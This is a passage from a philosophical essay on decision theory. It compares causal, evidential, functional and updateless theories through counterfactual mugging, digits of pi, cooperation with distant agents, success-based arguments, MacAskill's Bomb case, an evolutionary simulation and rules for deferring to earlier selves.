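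Another reply holds the other people's answers fixed, as CDT does. If she expects them to say no, saying yes is worth only 0.1 × 100 = 10, because on tails she would cause a disagreement. Followers of CDT who have agreed to say no will therefore keep the agreement without being bound to it. But if she expects the others to say yes, saying yes is worth 910 and saying no is worth 70, so a group that starts with the wrong expectation will keep giving the wrong answer. The two calculations conflict for someone who updates on being a decider and also assumes that the others' answers vary with hers, as a follower of EDT would.

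An agent can also accept the belief but reject the choice. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) distinguishes how confident an agent should be, given her observations, from what quantity she should maximise. A follower of UDT can agree that a decider should bet at nine to one on tails if the bet affects only her, but still say no because her answer is part of a policy that also takes effect when she is not a decider.

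### Why an agent might count them

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny asks why someone who does not already follow UDT might pay in cases like Nesov's. Stastny compares four reasons, which apply to different agents.

An earlier commitment is the least controversial source of value here. A follower of CDT or EDT who expects to meet such predictors can turn herself into Son of X, who keeps the commitments she would have wanted to make. Oesterheld adds in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that a commitment can still be worth making after the coin has landed, as long as the agent doesn't know the result. For a follower of CDT, the commitment must also come before the predictor examines her. None of this applies to someone who learns of the game and the result at the same time, as in Nesov's story.

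An agent might instead care about what happens on the other branch. If she gives a dollar there more than 1% of the weight she gives a dollar here, the $10,000 outweighs the $100. She doesn't need to have made a commitment, but she does need to be fairly confident that the other branch exists or to care about things that never happen. This reason doesn't work for a follower of CDT, because paying doesn't cause the predictor to do anything on the other branch.

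Perhaps a person who pays also cares only about this branch, but wants above all to follow the rule that was best ex ante. Paying is then no sacrifice, since following the rule is worth more to her than $100. This interpretation makes her behaviour understandable but changes the problem. If the payoffs already included everything she valued, such as having acted rightly, she would again give up something for no benefit on this branch.

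A third reason to pay is that the agent might be the predictor's simulation, which can also be a reason to one-box in Newcomb's problem. If she is the simulation, the coin really landed heads, and her paying will earn the real agent $10,000. If she cares about the real agent's money, she should pay if the probability that she is the simulation is more than about 1%. This applies to followers of both CDT and EDT, whether or not they were ever able to commit. However, it implies that the predictor is not entirely honest, since he tells the simulation that the coin landed tails.

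Stastny says this reason looks simple but is messy in its details. A rough simulation might choose differently from the real agent. The predictor could also simulate someone who reasons exactly as she does but has different goals and would gain nothing by enriching her. This is mainly a problem for followers of CDT, who count only what the simulation's own choice causes.

The number of simulations can also distort the answer. Suppose the predictor asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads, so that paying loses 50 cents ex ante. On heads, he runs two simulations to make his forecast. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be either simulation or the real person, and who expects both simulations to choose as she does, will value paying at

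2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = 33

She has made the same double count as the deciders, and would pay for a bet that loses on average.

This kind of trouble leads to the fourth reason, which is to reject updating altogether. Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact that one exists or is a particular observer. Stastny notes that some combinations of anthropic rules and decision theories allow Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss. An agent who never updates avoids this problem, and Stastny thinks the case for UDT rests mostly on this advantage. A commenter on the post objected that nobody can escape anthropic questions, because any use of evidence requires a view of how likely one's observations were in each possible world. An agent who never updates also still needs a prior to judge policies by.

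### When the other branch is impossible

All of this assumes that the coin could have landed heads. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a digit of pi. The predictor tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, and asks her for $100 because it is even. If it had been odd, he would have given her $10,000, provided that she would have paid on an even digit. There is no possible world in which the digit is odd, but an agent who hasn't calculated it may think odd and even equally likely, so being disposed to pay still seems to be worth an expected $4,950.

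It is not obvious how the predictor could make his forecast in this version. Suppose the digit he chooses is odd, like the 10,001st, which is 5. He has to work out what she would do if it were even. Nesov suggests that he could alter a copy of her program. The predictor would find the routine that calculates the digit, replace its answer with "even", leave everything else unchanged and see whether the program pays.

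A reader objected that there is no single correct way to do this. An agent's knowledge of a mathematical fact may be spread throughout her reasoning, so what the altered program does will depend on which parts the predictor changes. The difficulty is clearest in the question of what she would do if 1 were an even number. By contrast, it makes sense to ask what she would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even, because the predictor could run her program with that message as input.

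*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying even after checking the digit. Suppose an agent who cannot yet calculate the millionth digit writes a program to play the game for her. The program will have enough computing power to find the digit, so she has to decide only whether it should pay when asked. Making it pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If she is willing to bet on unknown digits at all, she will write a program that pays. To choose consistently with that program, she must keep her original probabilities for mathematical facts. She would then have to pay even when the answer is as obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4. The post leaves open whether this conclusion can be avoided.

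A comment on the same post argues that if the digit is odd, an agent who checks it properly will find that it is odd, so there is no fact about what she would do after verifying that it was even. The predictor can deceive her only if she doesn't check. This blocks the argument when checking is part of the game, but not when she commits herself before she can check.

Most of Stastny's reasons are weaker here. A commitment works if the agent made it while she was unsure of the digit, but it gives her no reason to ignore mathematical facts she knew from the start. To care about the other branch, she would have to care about what happens in impossible worlds, which Stastny finds nonsensical. Nobody can simulate an agent in an impossible world either. At most, the predictor could simulate someone he had tricked into getting the digit wrong. An agent who is unsure of her arithmetic might therefore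 pay, but she would not have this doubt about a simple enough fact.

| Reason for paying | Who can use it | Applies without a chance to commit? | Applies when the coin is a digit of pi? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier commitment | Followers of CDT and EDT | No | Yes, if she committed before knowing the digit |
| Caring about the other branch | Followers of EDT | Yes, if she thinks the branch exists | Only if she cares about impossible worlds |
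| Possibly being a simulation | Followers of CDT and EDT | Yes | Only if someone could have deceived her about the digit |
| Rejecting updating | Anyone willing to give up CDT and EDT | Yes | Only if she also keeps her prior beliefs about mathematics |

One reader tried to defend paying with a chain of agreements. An agent who knows that the digit is odd can make an agreement with a version of herself who doesn't know the digit, and that version has reason to take seriously an agent who knows that it is even. This gives the agent who knows that it is even some influence, although she is impossible because the digit is odd. But the argument assumes that an agent who knows the digit should still care about a version of herself who doesn't.

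How the predictor chose the digit may matter more than whether that digit could have been different. If he chose it by rolling dice, he could have ended up with an odd digit, and the case is equivalent to the coin toss. There may also be other worlds where he bet on the opposite result. The other branch is impossible only if he had to use this digit and this rule.

### If the other branches are real

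According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs on some branch of the universe. If the predictor used a quantum coin, it would land heads on some branch, and someone there with the agent's past would receive $10,000. Nesov excludes this by assuming that the coin landed tails on nearly all branches, so that paying benefits almost nobody who exists.

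*SUDT*, a forum post on a simple version of updateless theory, argues that an agent can be confident about which world she is in while a version of her still exists in the other and affects what happens there. If that is right, the effects on the other branch are real, but they give her a reason to pay only if she cares about that branch. If she wants only to be richer herself, on this branch, she loses $100 by paying, no matter how many other versions of her become rich.

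Real branches also matter to followers of CDT. Nothing on one branch can cause anything on another after they separate, but a commitment an agent makes today causes the behaviour of all her later versions on different branches. Oesterheld therefore thinks that a follower of CDT has reason to make her future versions cooperate with each other, though not with strangers whose thinking she has never influenced.

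### Cooperation with distant agents

Oesterheld's main argument extends this to strangers, for agents who accept that correlation is a reason to act. It starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people each choose, without communicating, between getting $5 for themselves and giving $2 to each of the other nineteen. Each receives $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes the $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking the money than by giving. But if her choosing to give raises her probability that each of the others gives by *c*, it raises her expected winnings from them by $38*c* and costs her $5, so giving is worthwhile if *c* is above about 13%.

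People on Earth rarely have such strong correlations, and they usually have better evidence about each other. But if the universe is large enough, it contains a vast number of agents who can never interact, some of whom reason about these problems as we do. Suppose one of them wants only to reduce suffering, in a region that has almost none left. She can achieve 1 more unit for her own goal, or 100 for distant agents who value art and discovery. Elsewhere, an art lover may be surrounded by suffering that would be easy to relieve. If they reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second will help too.

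To see when this is worthwhile, suppose there are *n* such agents and their choices are perfectly correlated. Each can produce *b* for her own values or *h* for the values of *k* others, whom she picks at random. If they all help, each agent has a chance of *k*/*n* of benefiting from each of the *n* decisions, so she expects

*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *h* = *kh*

She should help if *kh* is greater than *b*. This condition includes neither the number of cooperators nor the number of people who never cooperate. The agents she helps don't need to be able to help her, because others whom she cannot reach may help her instead.

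Real correlations would be far from perfect, but Oesterheld thinks a large enough number of agents can make up for this. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, that agent can expect ten million more cooperators. Oesterheld distinguishes this from a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous reward, because some of the billion will almost certainly be affected if their choices are otherwise mostly independent.

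The correlation depends on why she acts. If she helps because of this argument, she learns little about agents who reject it or have never considered it. A player called Dennis also cannot gain by adopting the policy "everyone should give except Dennis", because the same reasoning would lead another player, Dana, to make an exception for Dana.

Information about the others can also remove the reason to cooperate. Suppose a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells a player in the twenty-person game that eighteen of the other nineteen will keep their money. Her choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so she keeps her money if she follows EDT. If everyone hears such predictions, nearly everyone keeps their money. An updateless player would give anyway, because having a policy of giving regardless of what the postal worker says makes it more likely that the others have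 the same policy.

A related calculation separates those who pay for cooperation from those who benefit. It uses the game in which each player either accepts a 1% risk of her own death or imposes a 2% risk on the other. Suppose many pairs throughout the universe play it. K and C again stand for kindness and correlation, but the agent now has a separate K and C for each player. Writing E for the average over all players, her cooperating has

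Benefit: 2% × E[C] × E[K]

Cost: 1% × E[CK]

The loss involves the average of the product because the players who take the extra risk are those whose choices correlate with hers, while the people they save could be anyone. If we divide the loss and the benefit by E[C], we find that she should cooperate if her average concern for those who take the risk, weighted by C, is less than twice her average concern for players in general.

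For example, suppose a tenth of players reason as she does and have a C of 0.1, while the rest have a C of zero. If K is 0.5 for everyone, the benefit is 0.01% and the loss is 0.005%, so she should cooperate. If K is 0.9 for those who reason like her and 0.1 for the rest, the benefit falls to 0.0036% and the loss rises to 0.009%, so she should defect. An impartial agent therefore has a much stronger reason to cooperate than one who cares mainly about people like herself.

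The size of C matters less than one might expect, because making every C a hundred times smaller reduces both sides equally, but the total across all other players must still outweigh her own part in the calculation. Someone who cares only about her own survival gains nothing from the size of the universe.

### Estimating the correlations

None of these quantities is easy to measure. Oesterheld points out that the relevant correlation is in an agent's beliefs and need not appear in a record of behaviour. If two similar agents always cooperate, their record has no variation from which to calculate a correlation, even though seeing one cooperate for the first time would have been good evidence about the other. The choices an agent has already seen other people make may also account for most of the resemblance between her decision and theirs, leaving C close to zero.

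Oesterheld cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment as a rough indication of how people reason. Participants defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected and 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know. One would expect this if some of them treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's. The usual explanation is that they were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong intuitions of this kind. If he is right, the decisions of someone who acts on the argument correlate only weakly with the average person's.

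Another worry is that she may correlate only with near-copies of herself, who would mostly share her values, so she would gain little by compromising with them. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different values can use the same decision theory. Negative correlations are also possible, and would mean that her cooperating made some agents less likely to cooperate. But agents can't all be opposites of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same. In a large group, positive correlations can therefore add up to far more than negative ones.

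The calculations also assume that the agents face matching choices. In practice, one agent might be able to help many others with little sacrifice while another can help only a few. If the first makes a given sacrifice, it is unclear how much help it can infer that the second will give. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of their goals, but they would need to arrive at similar weights without communicating and have some idea of what distant agents value. If the universe is infinite, even the averages may be undefined. Oesterheld does not have a solution, but expects one to preserve most of the conclusions that hold for finite numbers.

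## Whether doing better shows that a choice was rational

Most arguments for counting predictions and cross-branch effects as sources of value appeal at some point to results. One-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers, and taunt them with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Similarly, travellers who would pay the driver get out of the desert more often than those who would not.

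1. People who take one box predictably end up richer than people who take both, although the two groups have the same information and want the same thing.
2. The rational way to choose is the way that can be expected to serve one's aims best.

One-boxers conclude that taking one box is rational.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that Nozick described only the agent's confidence in the predictor, which implies nothing about anyone's actual winnings. The first premise, that one-boxers are richer, therefore depends on imagining a world where that confidence is justified. Most causalists accept the premise on this understanding but dispute what it proves.

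### Unequal opportunities

Suppose a hundred one-boxers and a hundred two-boxers play against a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people get 1,000,000 | 1 person gets 0 | 990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1 person gets 1,001,000 | 99 people get 1,000 | 11,000 |

Among people who faced a full box, two-boxers got 1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people who faced an empty box. Two-boxers got less on average only because nearly all of them faced an empty box. Similarly, a hospital that admits the sickest patients can have more deaths than its rival while giving better treatment. Causalists conclude that one-boxers had better opportunities and made slightly worse use of them. Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis, added that if a predictor rewards irrational choices, irrational people will naturally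 be richer.

Greene objects to the phrase "rewarding irrationality". The predictor pays people because he expects them to take one box, and he would pay just as much to someone who did so out of superstition. At most, he rewards an act that happens to be irrational, and causalists need a separate argument to show that one-boxing is irrational. Greene thinks causalists should accept that rational people do worse here.

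One-boxers also reject the comparison with the hospital, since how it would treat its patients had no effect on how sick they were when they arrived. They say a way of choosing is at fault if it predictably brings worse opportunities. Greene reports that Arif Ahmed measures an act's success by its "foreseeable actual expected return", which one calculates by holding fixed only what the act gives no evidence about. The act does give evidence about the prediction, so the prediction can vary, and the relevant figures are the averages in the last column.

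The argument from success does not support EDT in general. When both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, followers of EDT take both and end up poor, so the same argument can be made against EDT.

### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing medicines, who changes one thing and records the effects. If the theorist varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If she varies the decision theory people follow, those whose theory recommends one box usually get $1 million and the others usually get $1,000, whether the box is closed or transparent. Both experiments measure causal effects, provided people adopt their theories before the forecast. On this view, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about causation and disagree only about what to test.

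Greene favours testing theories of rational choice by how well the people who follow them do. If two people have the same aims, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd for the more rational one to do predictably worse. Greene also draws on Schelling, who asked people in separate rooms to say "heads" or "tails" and offered them a prize if they matched. Choosing at random wins half the time, but most people say "heads" and so win more often. Schelling held that the rule that works best is rational, however one justifies it. His example doesn't separate testing theories from testing acts, though, because saying "heads" is also the best act for anyone who expects the other person to say it.

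The smoking lesion problem shows how an experiment differs from a survey. The lesion is less common among abstainers than among smokers, and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) infers that followers of EDT, who abstain, would end up healthier than followers of FDT. But if an experimenter assigned theories to people at random, the lesion would be equally common in every group, and the abstainers would miss the pleasure of smoking without being any healthier.

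Greene's test supports one-boxing less than one-boxers might want. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopted could have influenced it. An experiment that varied the forecast would then test whatever produced her rather than her theory. Greene finds a similar problem in the causal version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which ranks strategies by the agent's beliefs before she has any evidence. The ranking depends on how likely those beliefs make it that the forecast is still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, a one-boxing strategy yields 999,000 more than a two-boxing one if the forecast is still to come and 1,000 less if it has already been made, so the agent takes one box only if the probability that it is still to come exceeds 0.001. It is hard to say what probability someone with no evidence should assign.

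In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) questions whether success in following a theory is relevant to acts. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win follows other rules, such as not bringing her queen out too early. CDT and EDT are meant as standards for judging acts, as checkmate is the standard for winning. If the aim is instead to find the best procedure for people to follow, the answer will be a collection of rough habits, because nobody can calculate expected utilities all day. Greene avoids this last point by assuming unlimited powers of calculation. That makes the test cleaner, but a causalist can still object that it measures success in following a theory rather than whether each act is rational.

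### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a parent would want their daughter to follow FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in, because if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, the parent would want her to follow a different theory.

Defenders of the argument from success therefore restrict it to fair problems. Greene requires that the payoffs not depend on which theory the agent holds. If a demon kills followers of CDT, that does not show a flaw in CDT, just as poisoning patients who receive a flu treatment would not show a flaw in the treatment. Newcomb's problem meets Greene's condition because the predictor bases its payment on the act it forecasts, whatever theory leads the agent to that act.

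But Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge also meets this condition, since its demon pays anyone who would take both boxes in the original problem. To exclude that case, Yudkowsky and Soares use a stricter condition, under which the outcome may depend only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it too ties the money in a box to how someone would choose in a decision problem. However, the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the choice the agent is making, whereas the demon in the Revenge has forecast a choice she may never face.

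Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that the word "depend" raises a deeper problem. If it means evidential dependence, followers of EDT do best in fair problems. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect. FDT does best only if "depend" has the special sense FDT gives it. So there is good reason to exclude rewards for holding a theory, but applying the stricter condition requires first deciding what depends on a choice, and the theories disagree about that.

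The results also depend on who is included in the average. Schwarz imagines a man who would be miserable with children but would rather be miserable than never have existed. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a life without children is worth 10, a life with them 4, and never existing 0. If the man follows FDT, he reasons that if FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so he has children and gets 4. If he follows CDT, he takes his existence as given, has no children and gets 10. A reader replied that FDT makes people like him more likely to exist. Followers of CDT do better among people who exist, but this may reverse if the average includes people who were never born.

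Schwarz would rather compare how well people do when they face the same problems, however those problems arose. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin someone unless she pays $1, and she will never be in such a position again. Followers of CDT pay, and followers of FDT refuse. FDT's defenders point out that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but Schwarz answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits he cannot prove that this is the right way to compare theories.

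### Whether FDT gives definite advice

FDT has to determine what its followers would choose before anyone can count what they win. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, as with a forecast based only on a gene. But the appeal of one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor made the forecast.

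FDT's advice could also change abruptly. Suppose a lesion causes one-boxing and also fills the closed box by some physical process. FDT then recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone inspects the lesion and fills the box accordingly. If this makes him a predictor, FDT recommends taking only the closed box. Many cases lie between a simple mechanism and a sophisticated predictor, and at some point a tiny difference would have to reverse the recommendation.

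MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, and different things if it isn't. A reader of *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replied that the calculators run the same procedure with different labels, and that the philosopher David Chalmers has a workable account of when a physical system carries out a computation.

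One could avoid these difficulties by asking what the agent would expect to gain if she learned that her procedure recommended a given act. But that turns FDT into updateless EDT, which recommends against smoking if learning that her procedure recommended smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

Defenders of FDT accept that the theory is unfinished. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* argues that this is no reason to reject it, since people could have proposed CDT before anyone had a good account of causation. It adds that we already reason sensibly about mathematical impossibilities, as when we say that a program would have found a counterexample to a conjecture if there had been one. These are fair reasons to keep working on FDT, but they are less help to someone who wants to cite FDT's record of success, except in cases such as exact copies, where its advice is reasonably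 clear.

### Bomb

In his best-known objection, MacAskill grants that FDT gives definite advice. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

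To see why FDT recommends Left, suppose that she values her life at $10 million and would take Left if she saw no bomb. Her average loss then depends on what she would do if she saw a bomb, and on what the simulation saw.

| On seeing a bomb, she would | Average loss if the simulation saw a bomb | Average loss if the simulation saw no bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $10⁻¹⁷ | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Take Right | About $100 | $10⁻²² |

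MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. A commenter on the critique notes that if it saw no bomb, updateless theories recommend taking Right, as most people would. The objection therefore depends on the simulation having seen a bomb. In that version, a policy of taking Left carries almost no risk, because the predictor nearly always foresees it and leaves the box empty. It is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. FDT recommends following it even when she can see the bomb.

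MacAskill thinks taking Left violates a basic constraint, Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the best outcome. But the constraint also requires the hitchhiker in town to keep her $1,000 and the agent looking at a visible million to take both boxes, because they too know what each act would bring. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore cannot use the constraint against FDT, and must explain in some other way why burning to death is different.

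#### Replies and rejoinders

In another reply beneath MacAskill's critique, a commenter argues that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge a choice by how it performs across that whole process. On average, only one in a trillion trillion people with a policy of taking Left sees the bomb. MacAskill had objected that if we judge choices by prior beliefs, someone who once expected to prefer avocado should order an avocado sandwich even after tasting both and finding that she prefers hummus. The commenter points out that the best policy by her prior beliefs is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where the best policy differs from the best act for someone who sees the bomb.

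*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) also disputes MacAskill's charge that the theory makes bizarre recommendations. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) bases its defence on the link between the agent and the predictor. If the predictor's simulation computes the same function as the agent, she should choose as if she were deciding both outputs. This explains why a policy of taking Left nearly always works. But an agent who takes Left after reading the note is in the one case where the forecast and the choice differ.

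Defenders have also compared the agent in Bomb to a gambler who complains after losing an excellent bet. Unlike the gambler, she can still avoid the loss by paying $100. In the debate over the 2026 critique, one defender instead compared the case to a lottery ticket that is a bad buy even if, unknown to the buyer, it will win. This comparison fails because the agent can see the bomb, while the buyer doesn't know the ticket will win.

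*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* adds a case in which everyone is asleep and a predictor wakes only those who he predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. If being awake is valuable enough, then under FDT a woman who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, but the sacrifice is greater and the delay is longer. Anyone who would pay the driver but not cut off the leg has to explain why those differences matter.

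Some defenders answer that the agent might be the simulation, in which case taking Left would save the real person $100. The critique replies that we can suppose the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent knows she is real, and that a selfish simulation would not care about the real person's money. A defender on LessWrong suggested similarly that a blackmail victim who refuses to pay is probably only a hypothetical version of herself. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

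### An evolutionary simulation

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tried to settle the matter with a computer model in which successful types of agent multiply. In the main experiment, 10,000 agents played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times per generation, each time with a randomly chosen partner. Both players got 7 if they cooperated and 4 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with odds that depended on their scores, and another 0.1% changed type at random.

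A third of the agents always defected, as followers of CDT would. Another third always cooperated, and the rest followed FDT. Each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents calculated that they should cooperate only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, their expected score was 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. The FDT agents came to dominate the population.

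When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and did no better than the CDT agents. They began to take over when the signal was right about 65% of the time. Even when nearly all agents started as CDT agents, FDT agents came to dominate, but only because random changes of type produced enough of them to meet one another.

In a second game, agents faced transparent boxes and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT took over within 200 generations, even when every agent started with CDT. When Topper chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs. The predictor's lowest accuracy in those three runs was 68.9%.

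In the third game, everyone tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. FDT agents took into account that others like them would make the same guess, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper had programmed followers of CDT to ignore one another when estimating the average, and concedes that this made them rather shallow. A follower of CDT can predict what similar people will guess without supposing that she controls their guesses, so we can learn little about CDT from this result.

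The first two games support the premise that people who respond well to being predicted do better on average, which causalists already accept. Schwarz explicitly rejects average success in a population as a test of rationality, so a simulation that measures fitness that way cannot persuade him.

We also can't tell from selection why an agent behaves as she does. Schwarz notes that a follower of CDT with a vengeful streak will refuse blackmail because she would rather be ruined than give in, and that one who cares about her twin will cooperate with the twin. A population of such people could do as well as followers of FDT in these cases. They would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks people almost never face that choice in real life. Topper disagrees, arguing that people treat those who seem trustworthy better and can judge trustworthiness better than chance. That is a reason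 to expect trustworthy people to prosper, whether they reason by FDT or just dislike breaking their word.

### What philosophers choose

In the 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 44% of those who chose either one-boxing or two-boxing in the original problem chose one-boxing. If the causalist reply were plainly decisive, one would expect a much larger majority for two-boxing.

The question was about Newcomb's problem and did not measure support for FDT. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* claims that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT and takes this as strong evidence against it. It had first named one who did, then withdrew the name. The claim is the author's impression, not a survey result. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* reports from teaching that many students are willing to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker but usually begin to resist at counterfactual mugging. If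 that is typical, people find success a persuasive reason when the person who pays has also received the benefit, but much less so when the benefit goes to another branch.

### Judging acts and people separately

Perhaps the argument from success is right about dispositions and the causalist reply is right about acts. Pluralists about rationality hold that we can assess acts, dispositions and plans separately, and that the assessments may conflict. For the hitchhiker, refusing to pay once in town is the better act, but being someone who pays is the better disposition, and paying is part of the better plan.

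MacAskill proposes a version of CDT that evaluates everything by its effects, including both acts and dispositions. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because other people can often tell what someone is like and treat them accordingly. MacAskill denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, since the act and the disposition are different things.

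The proposal captures only some of the gains claimed for FDT. Like Greene's test, it does not count a forecast in favor of a one-boxing disposition if the forecast was made before the agent could have acquired that disposition. An evidential version would count such a forecast, but followers of CDT would object to that version for the same reason that they object to EDT.

Pluralism explains how people can agree about every payoff and still disagree about what is rational. It also removes the need to choose between Greene's two experiments, since each answers a legitimate question. But the traveller at the cash machine still has to decide whether to pay. If the assessment of acts should guide her, she should keep the money, as the causalist originally argued, but if the assessment of dispositions should guide her, she should pay. A pluralist who gives neither assessment priority can explain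 the case for each option but not which one she should choose.

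## Whose beliefs should settle the policy

Someone who counts effects on her past and on other branches still has to decide how much they are worth, and her earlier and later selves would value them differently. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 to her before the coin toss and −$100 once she has seen tails. Her later self knows more but ignores the branches that her observations have ruled out, which her earlier self took into account.

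### The case for waiting

Suppose a stallholder has to stock either umbrellas or sun hats. Umbrellas earn 10 if it rains, hats earn 10 if it stays dry, and the wrong stock earns nothing. The chance of rain is 50%, so choosing either now is worth 5 on average. If she can look at the sky first, she will choose correctly and earn 10.

Let V(A) be the value that her later self will give to an act A after hearing some news. Whatever the news is, the best act will be worth at least as much as any particular act. Averaged over everything she might hear, the value of the best act is therefore at least the average value of A. This holds for every A, including the one with the highest average:

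E[max V(A)] ≥ max E[V(A)]

The left-hand side is the average of the best values, which she gets by waiting. The right-hand side is the best of the average values, which she normally gets by choosing now. In the example, they are 10 and 5. If she waits for a forecast that is right 80% of the time, she can expect 8. If she waits for irrelevant news, such as a football result, she can still expect 5. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem of this kind in 1967, which states that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who maximises expected utility and conditions on what she learns.

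The argument assumes that she trusts her later beliefs. Her present estimate of each act must equal the average of the estimates she might later hold. This follows from the reflection principle, the rule that a person's present probabilities should be a weighted average of her possible later ones. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a change from a prior to a set of possible later beliefs can be modeled as conditioning if and only if they satisfy a general form of this principle. A stallholder who expects to be drunk by noon doesn't trust the beliefs she will have then, so the argument gives her no reason to wait.

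It also assumes that choosing an act now is worth no more than choosing the same act later. Suppose an observer pays the stallholder 6 if she chooses before she looks at the sky. Choosing now is then worth 5 + 6 = 11, and waiting is still worth 10. The information is no longer free, because she gives up 6 to get it. She should choose early whenever the bonus is larger than the value of the news, which is 5 for a look at the sky and 3 for the forecast.

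Now suppose the observer pays in advance if he foresees that she will sell umbrellas whatever the weather. She can look at the sky and still average 11 if she sells umbrellas anyway. But on a dry day, after being paid the 6, she would earn 10 more by switching to hats. If the observer foresees that she would switch, he pays nothing, so being disposed to act on what she sees lowers her average to 10.

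### The rule in UDT1.01

In simple decision problems, the agent knows from the start how each of her acts would affect every branch, so her selves disagree only about which branch they are on. A real agent works out many of these effects as she goes along, and often reaches conclusions she hadn't planned for. Selves on different branches may therefore reach different views and work against each other. To address this, Diffractor's algorithm, UDT1.01, uses different beliefs for different effects.

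| Effect of the choice | Whose beliefs estimate it |
|---|---|
| From here on | Her present self's |
| Retrocausal | Those of the earlier self who thinks the choice affects her |
| Cross-branch | Those of the last self who did not know which branch would come |

Take the farmer who loses 10 by giving grain to a neighbour and gains 50 by receiving it. In spring she thought that hail was equally likely to hit either farm. In June she learned that it hits the neighbour's farm nine times out of ten, and in August it did. A policy of giving has these values:

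By her spring beliefs: 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 10 = 20

By her June beliefs: 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 10 = −4

By her September beliefs: −10

UDT1.01 uses her June beliefs for the cross-branch effect because she held them until the hail fell, so she keeps her grain. If she had learned in June that hail was equally likely to hit either farm, she would have given the grain.

The general idea is to defer to the latest self who could still have made a commitment and had not yet seen its effects. The farmer's September self would say that the matter is settled because the hail has already fallen, but her June self would not want her to reason that way. Her spring self would rather wait to decide until she knew more. She can't defer to next year's self, because she doesn't yet know what she will believe then. She also shouldn't defer to the self on the branch where the hail hit her own farm, because that self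 isn't in her past and could never have bound her. In mathematical cases, there may be no fact about what such a self would believe.

An agent who uses an earlier self's beliefs can still take into account what she has learned since. Suppose Parfit's hitchhiker hears in town that the driver gives everyone a lift. Back in the desert, she could have judged that paying after hearing this would not help get her rescued, so even going by her earlier beliefs, she can keep her money.

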